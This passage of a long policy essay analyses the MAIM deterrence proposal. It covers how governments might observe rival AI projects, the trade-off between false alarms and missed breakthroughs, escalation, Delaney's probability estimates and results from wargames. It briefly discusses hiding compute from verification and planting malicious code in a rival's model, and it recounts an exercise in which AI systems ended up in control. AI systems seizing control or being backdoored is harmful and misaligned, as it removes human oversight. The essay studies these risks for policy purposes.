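Arnold's third reason is the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China would find it easier to watch its rival, because American labs have poor security and Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own people more freely. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but a company can keep its best model private. This imbalance is a problem for MAIM because, as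 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, a sabotage regime is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing.

Arnold's fourth problem is that governments can learn much of the rest only by spying. A country that catches a spy in one of its labs can't easily tell whether the spy was checking for a recursion or stealing the means to start one. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. Governments might also exaggerate their progress. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons. AI companies might exaggerate to impress investors.

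Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics, makes a similar argument in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather planes collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and thinks that people may recognize it only gradually.

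### Estimating progress from outside in 2026

By late 2026, outsiders had new reasons to doubt that a project's size showed how capable its AI was. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered Anthropic's December disclosures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It reported that the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimated the computing power used to train its models. One of those people, LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov, had guessed, partly from the company's likely profit margins, that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate to about 25,000 chips.

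Such overestimates can cause a government to miss a dangerous project as well as raise false alarms. Nesov overestimated how much hardware it took to make the Opus models, whose abilities anyone could already test. An intelligence agency that made the same mistake might ignore a cluster of 25,000 chips as too small to matter.

The computing power that went into training used to be a better guide to a model's capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model. Developers now also rely on methods such as distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one.

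Large clusters can also cause false alarms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a big new data center may well have nothing to do with superintelligence. Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistaking the purchases for a sudden push ahead. That mistake may become less likely, since Epoch AI expects that the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years.

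A government would also have trouble identifying a medium-sized project among the world's other large data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, so 25,000 would use about 33. It cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with capacities above 10 megawatts. A foreign agency could probably find the building, but it would have to work out which of several hundred housed the project.

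Hiding the data center itself is harder, though not impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and expects that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 40 clusters of 25,000 chips, although it's very unlikely that one government has them all. The paper finds that a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but can't rule one out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting a cluster under the sea is feasible only under demanding conditions, but that the site would be much harder to detect once it was finished, unless maintenance revealed it.

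Activity inside a lab is even harder to see. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Someone who relied on public information would have learned of the August model more than three months late, though China's spies may have known sooner. If AI were advancing at ten times the old pace, that delay would hide about two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

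Better data don't always settle the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But measures of what the models could do had not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A foreign analyst might therefore conclude from the loss figures, but not from the test scores, that a recursion had begun. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in the public models they tested.

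Outsiders can still learn something about rival projects. Nesov guessed that an early version of Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that matching it would take about 10^26 even with the better methods of 2026. If that's right, the strongest models still need large installations, and watching these is a sensible way to start, although it can't show which of them is close to a recursion.

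### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

In the early Cold War, American intelligence made both of the errors Arnold worries about. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

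A government can make either error rarer by becoming more or less suspicious, but the other error then becomes more common. In a made-up example, an agency watches 51 large AI projects, of which 50 are harmless and one is a recursion, and scores each on how suspicious it looks. The harmless projects' scores form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The recursion's possible scores form the same curve around an average of 2. The government attacks any project that scores above a chosen limit.

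| Evidence and limit | Chance of missing the recursion | Harmless projects attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Attack above 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Attack above 1 | 16% | 8 |
| Attack above 0 | 2% | 25 |
| Better evidence (the recursion averages 3), attack above 2 | 16% | 1 |

With the same evidence, the government can miss fewer recursions only by attacking more harmless projects. Better evidence lets it reduce one error without increasing the other.

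How much evidence a government should require before attacking also depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose an attack always works but creates a risk of war equivalent to a loss of 50 for the attacker, while a rival's recursion would mean a loss of 1,000. Attacking then makes sense whenever the chance of a recursion is above 5%. If the chance were exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit harmless projects. The more firmly a government's leaders believe that superintelligence brings dominance, the less evidence they need. Arnold makes this point without numbers when he writes that a false negative would be an existential loss, whereas a government might survive the retaliation that follows a mistaken attack.

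He also fears a spiral in which each country tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack. This part of his argument is weaker, because sabotaging a rival's lab wouldn't stop the rival from sabotaging yours. Uncertainty can also make leaders more careful. Rehman suggests that doubts about the nuclear balance might weaken the temptation to strike first, and a government unsure where its rival's real project is can't be confident of hitting it.

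### What Arnold would change

As first steps, Arnold proposes watching more indicators and setting clear thresholds for action. He would track talent and energy as well as algorithms, model designs and data. Indirect signs like these can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A foreign agency might draw a similar conclusion about an AI lab if its best researchers disappeared from conferences while its electricity use kept rising.

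More indicators would mainly help a government avoid missing a breakthrough, but they could easily increase false alarms unless analysts weigh them together. If a harmless project has a 5% chance of looking suspicious on each of ten unrelated indicators, it has about a 40% chance of looking suspicious on at least one. The new indicators are also the hardest to observe. Agencies can measure electricity use from outside, but a valuable algorithm might be known to only a few dozen people.

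Clear thresholds would show rivals what to avoid and might stop frightened officials from lowering their standards of evidence in a crisis, but they wouldn't improve the evidence itself.

Outside access to the labs would help more. In its September report, Anthropic acknowledged that the world can't see inside AI labs, and planned to give evaluators from several independent organizations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. They would check its figures on automated research, for example. That should reduce both kinds of error for anyone who trusts the evaluators. But Beijing may not trust people chosen by an American company, and evaluators at a cooperating company can't say much about a secret project elsewhere. To detect secret projects, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with satellite images, suppliers' records and public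 sources, but expects difficulty detecting well-guarded hidden sites and training spread over many small clusters.

### Whether a policy of sabotage makes errors more costly

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give RAND. They argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's measures would reduce it.

They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make labs easier to observe. But the harm from misjudging a rival depends on how a government responds. The mistaken fear of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more missiles, which was expensive but didn't start a war. The surprise over DeepSeek took almost $600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value in a day, and people in Washington argued about export controls. Under a policy of sabotaging projects that seem to threaten dominance, officials would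 also have had to decide whether to attack DeepSeek.

An escalation ladder makes each mistake less harmful, because a government can begin with a brief disruption instead of a missile, but it may also make mistakes more frequent. If the attacker loses only 5 from quiet sabotage in the earlier example, attacking makes sense when the chance of a recursion is just 0.5%. Leaders would then have reason to interfere with many projects that are almost certainly harmless, and the victims might not see each attack as minor, especially after repeated attacks.

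The threat of sabotage can also make AI projects harder to observe. Anthropic volunteered its December figures to help labs agree on how to pace AI development. It would have had less reason to reveal its unreleased models if it thought a foreign government might treat them as grounds for an attack. Arnold considers it rational for a threatened state to hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push states toward inspections. A state with nothing to hide might want to prove it, but only if it trusted the inspectors not to steal its methods or identify targets for sabotage.

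The answer to Arnold's objection works best if states would sabotage one another even without a doctrine of sabotage. In that case, warnings and mild first steps probably make mistakes less dangerous. If governments would otherwise just spy, worry and spend more on their own AI, some intelligence errors would lead to attacks under the doctrine. The early record fits this second possibility better, since DeepSeek's surprise success led to no known sabotage, though governments may become less patient as AI takes over more AI research.

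## Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence is the best available option

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM mainly by arguing that states would sabotage one another even without a doctrine. In a September 2025 essay that also answers several critics, they argue that superintelligence will push states toward conflict whatever anyone recommends, so governments should set some rules for that conflict.

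AI Frontiers, which published the essay, isn't a neutral venue. Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief, and the Center for AI Safety, where he and Khoja work, funds it. The magazine discloses these ties below the essay, and it had also published Arnold's critique. In a note recommending the essay, Khoja wrote that it "perhaps does a better job than the original" paper in arguing for deterrence. The essay is more focused than the paper, since it sticks to sabotage and leaves out terrorism and chipmaking.

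### Compared with what?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM, including RAND's fear of premature attacks and Arnold's doubts about observability, are really complaints about racing to superintelligence. If they are right, critics who show that MAIM is dangerous still have to show that a race without it would be safer.

It's right to judge a policy against the available alternatives, and in 2026 a race was a fair alternative to compare with MAIM. In June the historian Niall Ferguson described two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

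But Ferguson's race differs somewhat from the one Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. He finds that its only constraints are financial and physical, so fear of sabotage isn't holding anyone back. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the world without MAIM as "the default regime of unstructured preemption," in which states attack one another's projects without agreed warnings or limits. They write that if rational states don't adopt cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable." MAIM looks good compared with that world, but less so compared with a race in which governments mostly spy on each other and spend more money.

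A made-up calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that under MAIM there is a 60% chance that one state sabotages another, because a threat fails or somebody misreads the evidence, and that escalation ladders keep the chance of this leading to war down to 5%. The risk of war is then 3%. Suppose that without MAIM, the chance of sabotage leading to war is 10%.

| Chance of sabotage without MAIM | Risk of war without MAIM | Risk of war with MAIM |
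|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% |

Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation unavoidable, which puts them in the top row or above it. Someone in the bottom row can accept everything they say about the value of escalation ladders and still think that MAIM would make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger if the risk of losing control over AI is counted alongside the risk of war. Suppose an uninterrupted race has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control, and MAIM would halve that chance by slowing the riskiest research. If loss of control and war are equally bad, those five percentage points outweigh the two that MAIM adds to the risk of war in the bottom row. Someone who expects little sabotage could therefore still favor MAIM, provided the threat would slow the research. But MAIM would then mean accepting a greater risk of war in exchange for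 a slower race, which a government would find much harder to defend than calming a conflict that was coming anyway.

There isn't much sign yet that fear of sabotage is slowing anyone. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the leaders of Chinese AI labs talk openly about recursive self-improvement, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training." Hendrycks and Khoja themselves point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If these developers expected foreign governments to attack them for it, they would presumably be quieter. Perhaps they think any red line is still far off, but their behavior gives little evidence of the deterrence regime that the 2025 paper called the default.

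### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja also call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation." They argue that no government will halt its AI work just because a rival promises to do the same. A government has to be able to detect cheating and stop it. Inspections can detect cheating, but governments won't hurry to set them up without a strong reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual sabotage gives states a reason to reach an agreement, since most would rather be able to see and disrupt each other's projects than be in an all-out race. It would also let them stop a state that cheats. Governments would start with their own spies and hackers, then add measures such as chip tracking and data center inspections, and finally reach an agreement they could enforce.

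The basic logic of deterrence is sound. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. If states catch and stop a lone racer three times out of four, and both then get 2, as if the agreement had collapsed, racing alone yields 2.5 on average. That is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement, so each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With these payoffs, enforcement only has to work more than half the time.

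The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lends this some historical support. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing it.

But the calculation shows only that someone must be able to stop or punish violations, not that sabotage is the way to do it. Under the missile treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. If one side had cheated, the other could have quit and built more missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a recursion might put the cheat too far ahead for anyone to catch up, so other states would have to stop the project. That's a good answer for recursion, but it's less convincing for an agreement about chip factories, which take years to build, because sanctions would have time to work.

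Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran gives mixed evidence. Sabotage and sanctions preceded the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave inspectors extensive access until it fell apart after the United States withdrew in 2018. In June 2025, three months before the essay came out, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the international inspectors the next month, and they left the country. So covert sabotage didn't prevent an agreement, but open attacks reduced outside monitoring. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's preference for mild measures, though it also suggests that progress along their pathway can be reversed when mild measures fail.

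There may be other ways to get governments talking. On November 20, 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. Both governments might come to fear losing control of AI whether or not either threatens the other's labs. It's too early to call this a success for diplomacy because, as jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting adds little detail and the *Qiushi* article may not signal a change of policy. Guardrails without inspections would also be the kind of agreement that Hendrycks and Khoja distrust.

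### Which options are on the list

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence the "best option" in their essay's title, but they compare it with few others. Hendrycks and colleagues give a fuller comparison in the 2025 paper, where they reject three strategies.

One alternative is to leave AI alone, with no required safety tests, no limits on chip exports and free release of the most advanced models. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this would give terrorists and rival states dangerous tools. That's a strong objection, but it doesn't favor sabotage in particular, because a government can test models and restrict chip sales whether or not it also threatens foreign data centers.

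They also reject a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would stop developing AI once it reaches some dangerous level. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would carry on too.

The last strategy Hendrycks and Khoja reject is a single project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, such as an American Manhattan Project. They expect that satellites would spot it, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. This objection assumes, as MAIM does, that China would attack, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. They also mention an international consortium modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but say little about it because policymakers had shown less interest in it. That's a weak reason, since policymakers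 hadn't shown any interest in MAIM either before the paper proposed it.

Instead of relying on deterrence, governments could make AI projects and nuclear forces more resilient, an approach RAND analysts have since developed into a rival strategy. They could also offer assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of Russia shows why a bare promise of peaceful use wouldn't be enough, but the United States could also let foreign inspectors confirm that it wasn't running a recursion, or guarantee other countries access to the AI it built. Deterrence needs this kind of reassurance anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja write at length about what would happen to a state that raced, but very little about what a state would gain by holding back.

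Hendrycks and Khoja's most serious omission is a negotiated halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Abecassis cowrote, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without the risks that worry its authors. People could keep using today's safe AI. Because the countries involved wouldn't trust each other, the treaty would depend on verification, so Hendrycks and Khoja's objection to a voluntary moratorium doesn't apply to it.

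Hendrycks and Khoja might reply that a verified halt is just a mature form of MAIM. They write that minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaties, but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement." If MAIM can include an enforceable treaty, however, then it includes the best alternative to it, and it's unclear what someone would have to believe to disagree with the title.

Hendrycks and Khoja would start with threats, which a state can make today without anyone's permission, and use them to get inspections, while supporters of a treaty would start by negotiating. The comparison with an unregulated race can't settle this disagreement, because both approaches are meant to end that race. The comparison does give governments a good reason to have some way of stopping a country that cheats, which is roughly why Mowshowitz suggested keeping MAIM in reserve.

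In the last sentence of their essay, Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM the best way to maintain stability "as we develop systems that could disrupt nuclear deterrence." They assume that someone will develop those systems. The claim is plausible if that happens, but supporters of a halt want to prevent it.

### How the essay differs from the paper

The biggest change is that Hendrycks and Khoja treat disorganized sabotage as the default and MAIM as a set of measures for making it safer. Six months earlier, in 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" predicted that MAIM itself would become the default regime, which left it unclear why MAIM needed so much support. The new framing clears up much of the confusion between forecast and advice that Wildeford and Delaney complained about. It also makes the argument depend more on the forecast, because MAIM's measures would have much less to improve if states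 weren't going to attack one another anyway.

The term for the attacks has also changed. The paper's abstract describes MAIM as a regime of "preventive sabotage," but Hendrycks and Khoja write about preemption and use "preventive" for the wars they hope MAIM will avert. Preemption is easier to defend in law because it responds to an imminent threat, but changing the term doesn't make the threat any more imminent.

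The essay omits some of the paper's advice, including the suggestion to build data centers far from cities. It also omits the paper's account of what might come after the standoff. In the paper's conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues left room for a slow recursion under human supervision, so they weren't proposing to rule out automated AI research forever. The essay recommends that states move to a "more verifiably stable deterrence regime" but doesn't explain what they would eventually do with AI once they had one.

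Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is meant to hold off destabilizing projects, and the conflict they would cause, "for some years." This is consistent with the paper that proposed MAIM, which compared it with nuclear deterrence but did not call for the standoff to last for decades, as nuclear deterrence has. The shorter timeframe makes MAIM easier to defend, since inspections could be in place before better algorithms make AI projects too small to find.

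It also sets a deadline, but neither the essay nor the paper gives a schedule for meeting it. A month after the essay, Khoja published an article arguing that AI was already about halfway to human-level general intelligence, and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. If that's right, governments may have only a few years to go from spying on one another to inspecting one another's data centers.

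### What the authors have said since

Dan Hendrycks, Adam Khoja, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do not appear to have publicly withdrawn their support for MAIM, but in 2026 they mostly talked about other things.

Schmidt has moved furthest from the essay's argument. In a March 2026 interview at the Abundance Summit, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said, "I want to win the AI race," and that he wanted the United States to do whatever that took. He added that he wasn't suggesting "slowing anything down." The 2025 paper accepts ordinary competition, so he could hold both positions if winning means staying ahead without seeking dominance. He didn't make that distinction in the interview, and Chinese officials reading the transcript might not assume he meant it.

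Schmidt also said that no single government or company could stop or control AI. This is a strange claim from someone who had proposed deterrence by sabotage a year earlier, though it doesn't flatly contradict MAIM, which requires only that a government be able to stop a particular project. He still takes recursive self-improvement seriously. He described a company running perhaps a million AI researchers, and said that people in San Francisco expected this to lead to superintelligence within two or three years. He thought the science had not yet reached that point.

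Schmidt thought it might take a tragedy, such as an AI-enabled biological attack, to bring American and Chinese leaders together. He hoped it would be a small one, and stressed that this was a prediction, not a wish. If he's right, the threat of sabotage won't have led the two governments to cooperate before then.

Wang's public statements have changed to fit his new job. In a February speech transcribed in the Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026), he promoted "personal super intelligence" and responsible open-source technology. Open release is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's advice to keep the most capable models away from terrorists, though it might make a monopoly by one state less likely.

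Wang's employer, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in August that included advice on staying ahead of China. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the United States and its allies to build energy capacity and infrastructure faster. Wang's own November warning about self-improving AI is closer to the paper than Zuckerberg's essay is.

Judging by the titles on his AI Frontiers page, Hendrycks hasn't returned to deterrence in his later essays for the magazine. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. He suggests that the US government could step in once AI can do more of the research and companies depend less on their staff. He doesn't discuss how other countries might see this. If a government took control of its AI labs just as they were automating their research, it might only want to change their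 models' values, but a rival watching for a recursion could easily take the move for a bid for dominance.

Khoja's work has moved toward negotiation. His AI Frontiers page includes an August 2026 article, "An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are." The page credits it to Felix Choussat, but it also credits the deterrence essay to Hendrycks alone, so Khoja probably cowrote both. The article argues that a deal with China would not need futuristic technology to prevent cheating, because the two countries could instead give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

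This is compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 essay, which also called for inspections, and governments would still need some response to a company that shut the auditors out. But Hendrycks and Khoja expected states to need the pressure of mutual sabotage before they would build a verification system. If auditors could do most of the verification with existing methods, the main obstacle is political, and a government could offer access to its own companies before threatening another country's.

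## Estimates and exercises on whether sabotage would stop a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja's defense of MAIM depends on a forecast that states would sabotage one another's AI projects anyway. In his December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney collected the best reasons for and against a version of that forecast and gave a probability for each of his three claims.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
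| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

### The reasons behind each number

Delaney uses "almost powerless" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. He thinks China would probably see this coming, because it has capable spies and strong reasons to follow American AI. An intelligence explosion that took months or years would give China time to react. A faster one might surprise China, and a slower one might never put the United States far enough ahead to matter.

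However, he doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Spies can report what a lab is doing, but predicting how an unprecedented technology will affect the balance of power is much harder, and Chinese officials may find talk of AI dominance too speculative to act on.

Two readers disagreed with his 70% estimate. One thought it too low and gave 90%, arguing that AI that helps hackers or makers of biological weapons will threaten the Chinese government well before superintelligence does, and will force it to pay attention. The other, who thought China's leaders would find the idea outlandish, considered 70% too high. This reader also doubted that the United States would use superintelligence to remove those leaders, or that they had good reason to expect it.

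For the second step, Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity. The mildest are hacking and hiring American criminals to cut cables. Next come assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, and last are nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He expects China to be much less willing to use the severe ones.

The main reason to expect an attack is that governments will take large risks to keep their sovereignty, and the United States would find it hard to reassure China because nobody could hold it to its promises once it was dominant. As a remedy, Delaney considers giving American AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or building successors without the same rule, but he suspects that the United States wouldn't want to accept this constraint. He also points out that being able to defeat China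 doesn't mean being able to do it without heavy losses. A dominant United States might prefer to trade with China, or might hold back because a few surviving warheads could still destroy American cities.

The main reason to doubt that China would attack is that it would fear retaliation. AI data centers are so closely tied to the rest of the economy and to military power that an attack on them might look more aggressive than China intended. China might also expect to stay close behind by copying or stealing. While states hack each other all the time, a physical attack on a rival's civilian AI project would break with current norms. Delaney doesn't think this rules out an attack, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

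On the last step, he thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI, and a president could present the slowdown as a decision about safety. But hawks might win the argument in Washington. Officials might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Or the United States might continue training in underground data centers or spread it over many sites.

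Delaney also describes a way sabotage could work even if training continues. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had, and the US military might then be afraid to use the model. Because a false claim would be easy to make, the Americans would have reason to ignore such a claim unless China could show that its hackers had been inside the lab.

### How far to trust the 25%

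Small changes in the three estimates change the result a lot. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. For mild sabotage, the reader who gave the first step 90% gave the second 95% and the third 70%, which multiply to about 60%. For severe attacks, the same reader gave the second step only 20%, which lowers the product to about 13%, although the reader gave 17%.

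The 25% and 60% estimates differ partly because the two writers were estimating different things. Delaney counts the second step as true only if the attacks cause a delay of at least six months. The reader's 95% is the chance that China tries mild sabotage, and the reader's estimate for the last step accounts for doubts about whether it would accomplish much.

Delaney's definition also conflicts with his conclusion. He describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his numbers the chance of one is at least 42% (70% of 60%), whatever the United States does next. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

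The calculation also omits the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want. Delaney mentions that Washington might decide not to race if it expected attacks and expected to give in to them. China would then have no reason to attack, so the second step would never happen. The calculation would count this as a failure even though deterrence had fully worked.

Delaney multiplies his estimates after "taking these three premises as largely independent." The premises don't have to be independent if each estimate assumes that the previous steps have happened, and he words his estimates that way. But such estimates are very hard to make. For example, he says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. An attack would therefore be a sign that China expects Washington to give in, and China may have good reasons for expecting that.

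Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked. China can partly tell whether it would, so China attacks 80% of the time when the United States would back down and 30% of the time when it wouldn't. Overall, China still attacks 60% of the time. But the United States backs down after 80% of those attacks, so the chance of all three steps rises from 25% to about 34%.

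Other connections lower the result. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. China would then be more likely to attack, but the United States, already at war, would probably be less likely to back down. Clear evidence that superintelligence brings dominance could have a similar effect, because it would frighten China and make superintelligence more attractive to the United States. It isn't obvious which of these connections matters most, so 25% is a reasonable guess within a wide range.

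A six-month delay also wouldn't mean that MAIM was stable. Delaney treats stability as a further question, which depends mostly on verification. The more confident reader expected a few years of constant low-level hacking, without any mutual commitment to slow down. That period would end when training became cheap enough to hide, or when AI systems wrote such secure code that hacking stopped working and China didn't dare try anything worse. Either way, this reader thought sabotage would delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

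### What follows for policy

Delaney doesn't derive a policy from the 25%. His advice depends on whether someone prefers MAIM or an American race.

| Preference | Delaney's recommendations |
|---|---|
| MAIM over an American race | Build data centers in remote places; stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity; make China more aware of the dangers of a race; draw up war plans in advance so that leaders have better options in a crisis |
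| An American race over MAIM | Harden data centers and learn to train models across many sites; convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it; commit to severe retaliation for sabotage |
| Either | Develop verification; do research on making AI safe, so that any pause can be shorter; make AI risks more prominent to the US government, so that it watches AI work at home more closely |

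Combining the recommendations in the first two rows could be worse than following either alone. A government that hardened its labs while publicly warning that a race would be dangerous might give China more reason to attack and fewer mild ways to do so. The recommendations in the last row are useful whether the chance of successful sabotage is 10% or 60%, so they are the safest choice for anyone who doubts the arithmetic.

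### What happens when people play it out

Tabletop exercises are another way to study whether sabotage would stop a rival. Players act as governments and companies, take turns making decisions, and learn the consequences from a facilitator.

Abecassis wrote in his essay for MIRI that sabotage slowed both countries without halting either. He had observed this in two such games, one based on the scenario *AI 2027* and another he called "Superintelligence Rising," probably meaning the well-known game Intelligence Rising. The players commonly used covert sabotage, but he hadn't yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development. He called this "obviously a limited sample."

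If real sabotage worked like this, Delaney's second step could easily come true while MAIM still failed, because both sides would keep racing, only more slowly. Slowing both sides equally also wouldn't change who was ahead.

The game Intelligence Rising gives some support to the forecast that states would attack, but less to the claim that an attack would stop a rival. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They have also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

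In an exercise by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the conflict went beyond quiet sabotage, and non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers containing much of the world's computing power. The organizers had assumed a Chinese government that was competent, very worried about AI and unwilling to accept American dominance. The strikes made Taiwan even more important, because a month of its chip production now equaled a larger share of the computing power that remained. The AI systems ended up in control despite the strikes.

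China had trouble getting a pause in that game because it had little to offer a leading country that didn't want one. In another session, where the United States sought the pause, the players managed it easily. That is some evidence against Delaney's last step, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how Americans might react if China were racing to reach AGI. Participants advised the president after learning that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

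Participants disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would gave more serious consideration to options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous, and they wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures to act in time. Participants also often suggested more investment, looser energy regulation and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A country that fears a rival's project can always try to speed up its own, and that may look much more appealing than attacking a nuclear power.

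RAND has also designed Breakwater, a two-player game about instability in the US-China AI rivalry. RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications* lists a 2026 report that offers an overview of the game and "initial observations."

### What a few games can show

If sabotage would halt a rival's project a quarter of the time, three games in a row would still pass without a halt 42% of the time, and ten in a row about 6% of the time. A few games therefore can't rule out that sabotage sometimes works.

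In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) complain that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences. Most of the supposedly analytic games they reviewed hadn't properly measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or included enough runs for comparison. The Washington think tank CSIS used a better design for *Algorithmic Stability*, running its 2023 crisis games as a randomized trial, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in the scenario caused a change in behavior.

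In League and Dawson's own game, AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Using AI players could make hundreds of runs practical, but League and Dawson say nobody yet knows why such players escalate, so the results might reveal more about the AI models than about governments.

The biggest problem with using games to judge sabotage is that somebody has to decide what a cyberattack does to a training run, and playing more games wouldn't fix that either. If a facilitator rules that each attack delays a lab by three months, the players can't discover that a real attack would delay it by three weeks or a year. Abecassis's observation partly reflects what the facilitators found plausible. The facilitators may well be right, since labs keep backups and own a lot of hardware, but those facts are better evidence than the games.

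Games are more informative about how people think. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that a game's value, especially if it is played only once or twice, lies largely in how and why the players reached their decisions, so the discussion afterward is very important. In the six runs of Two Moonshots, people who had read the same briefing disagreed about whether being first mattered, and this affected the risks they were willing to take. Six runs can't show how often a president would order an attack.

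### Whether mutual restraint can be an equilibrium

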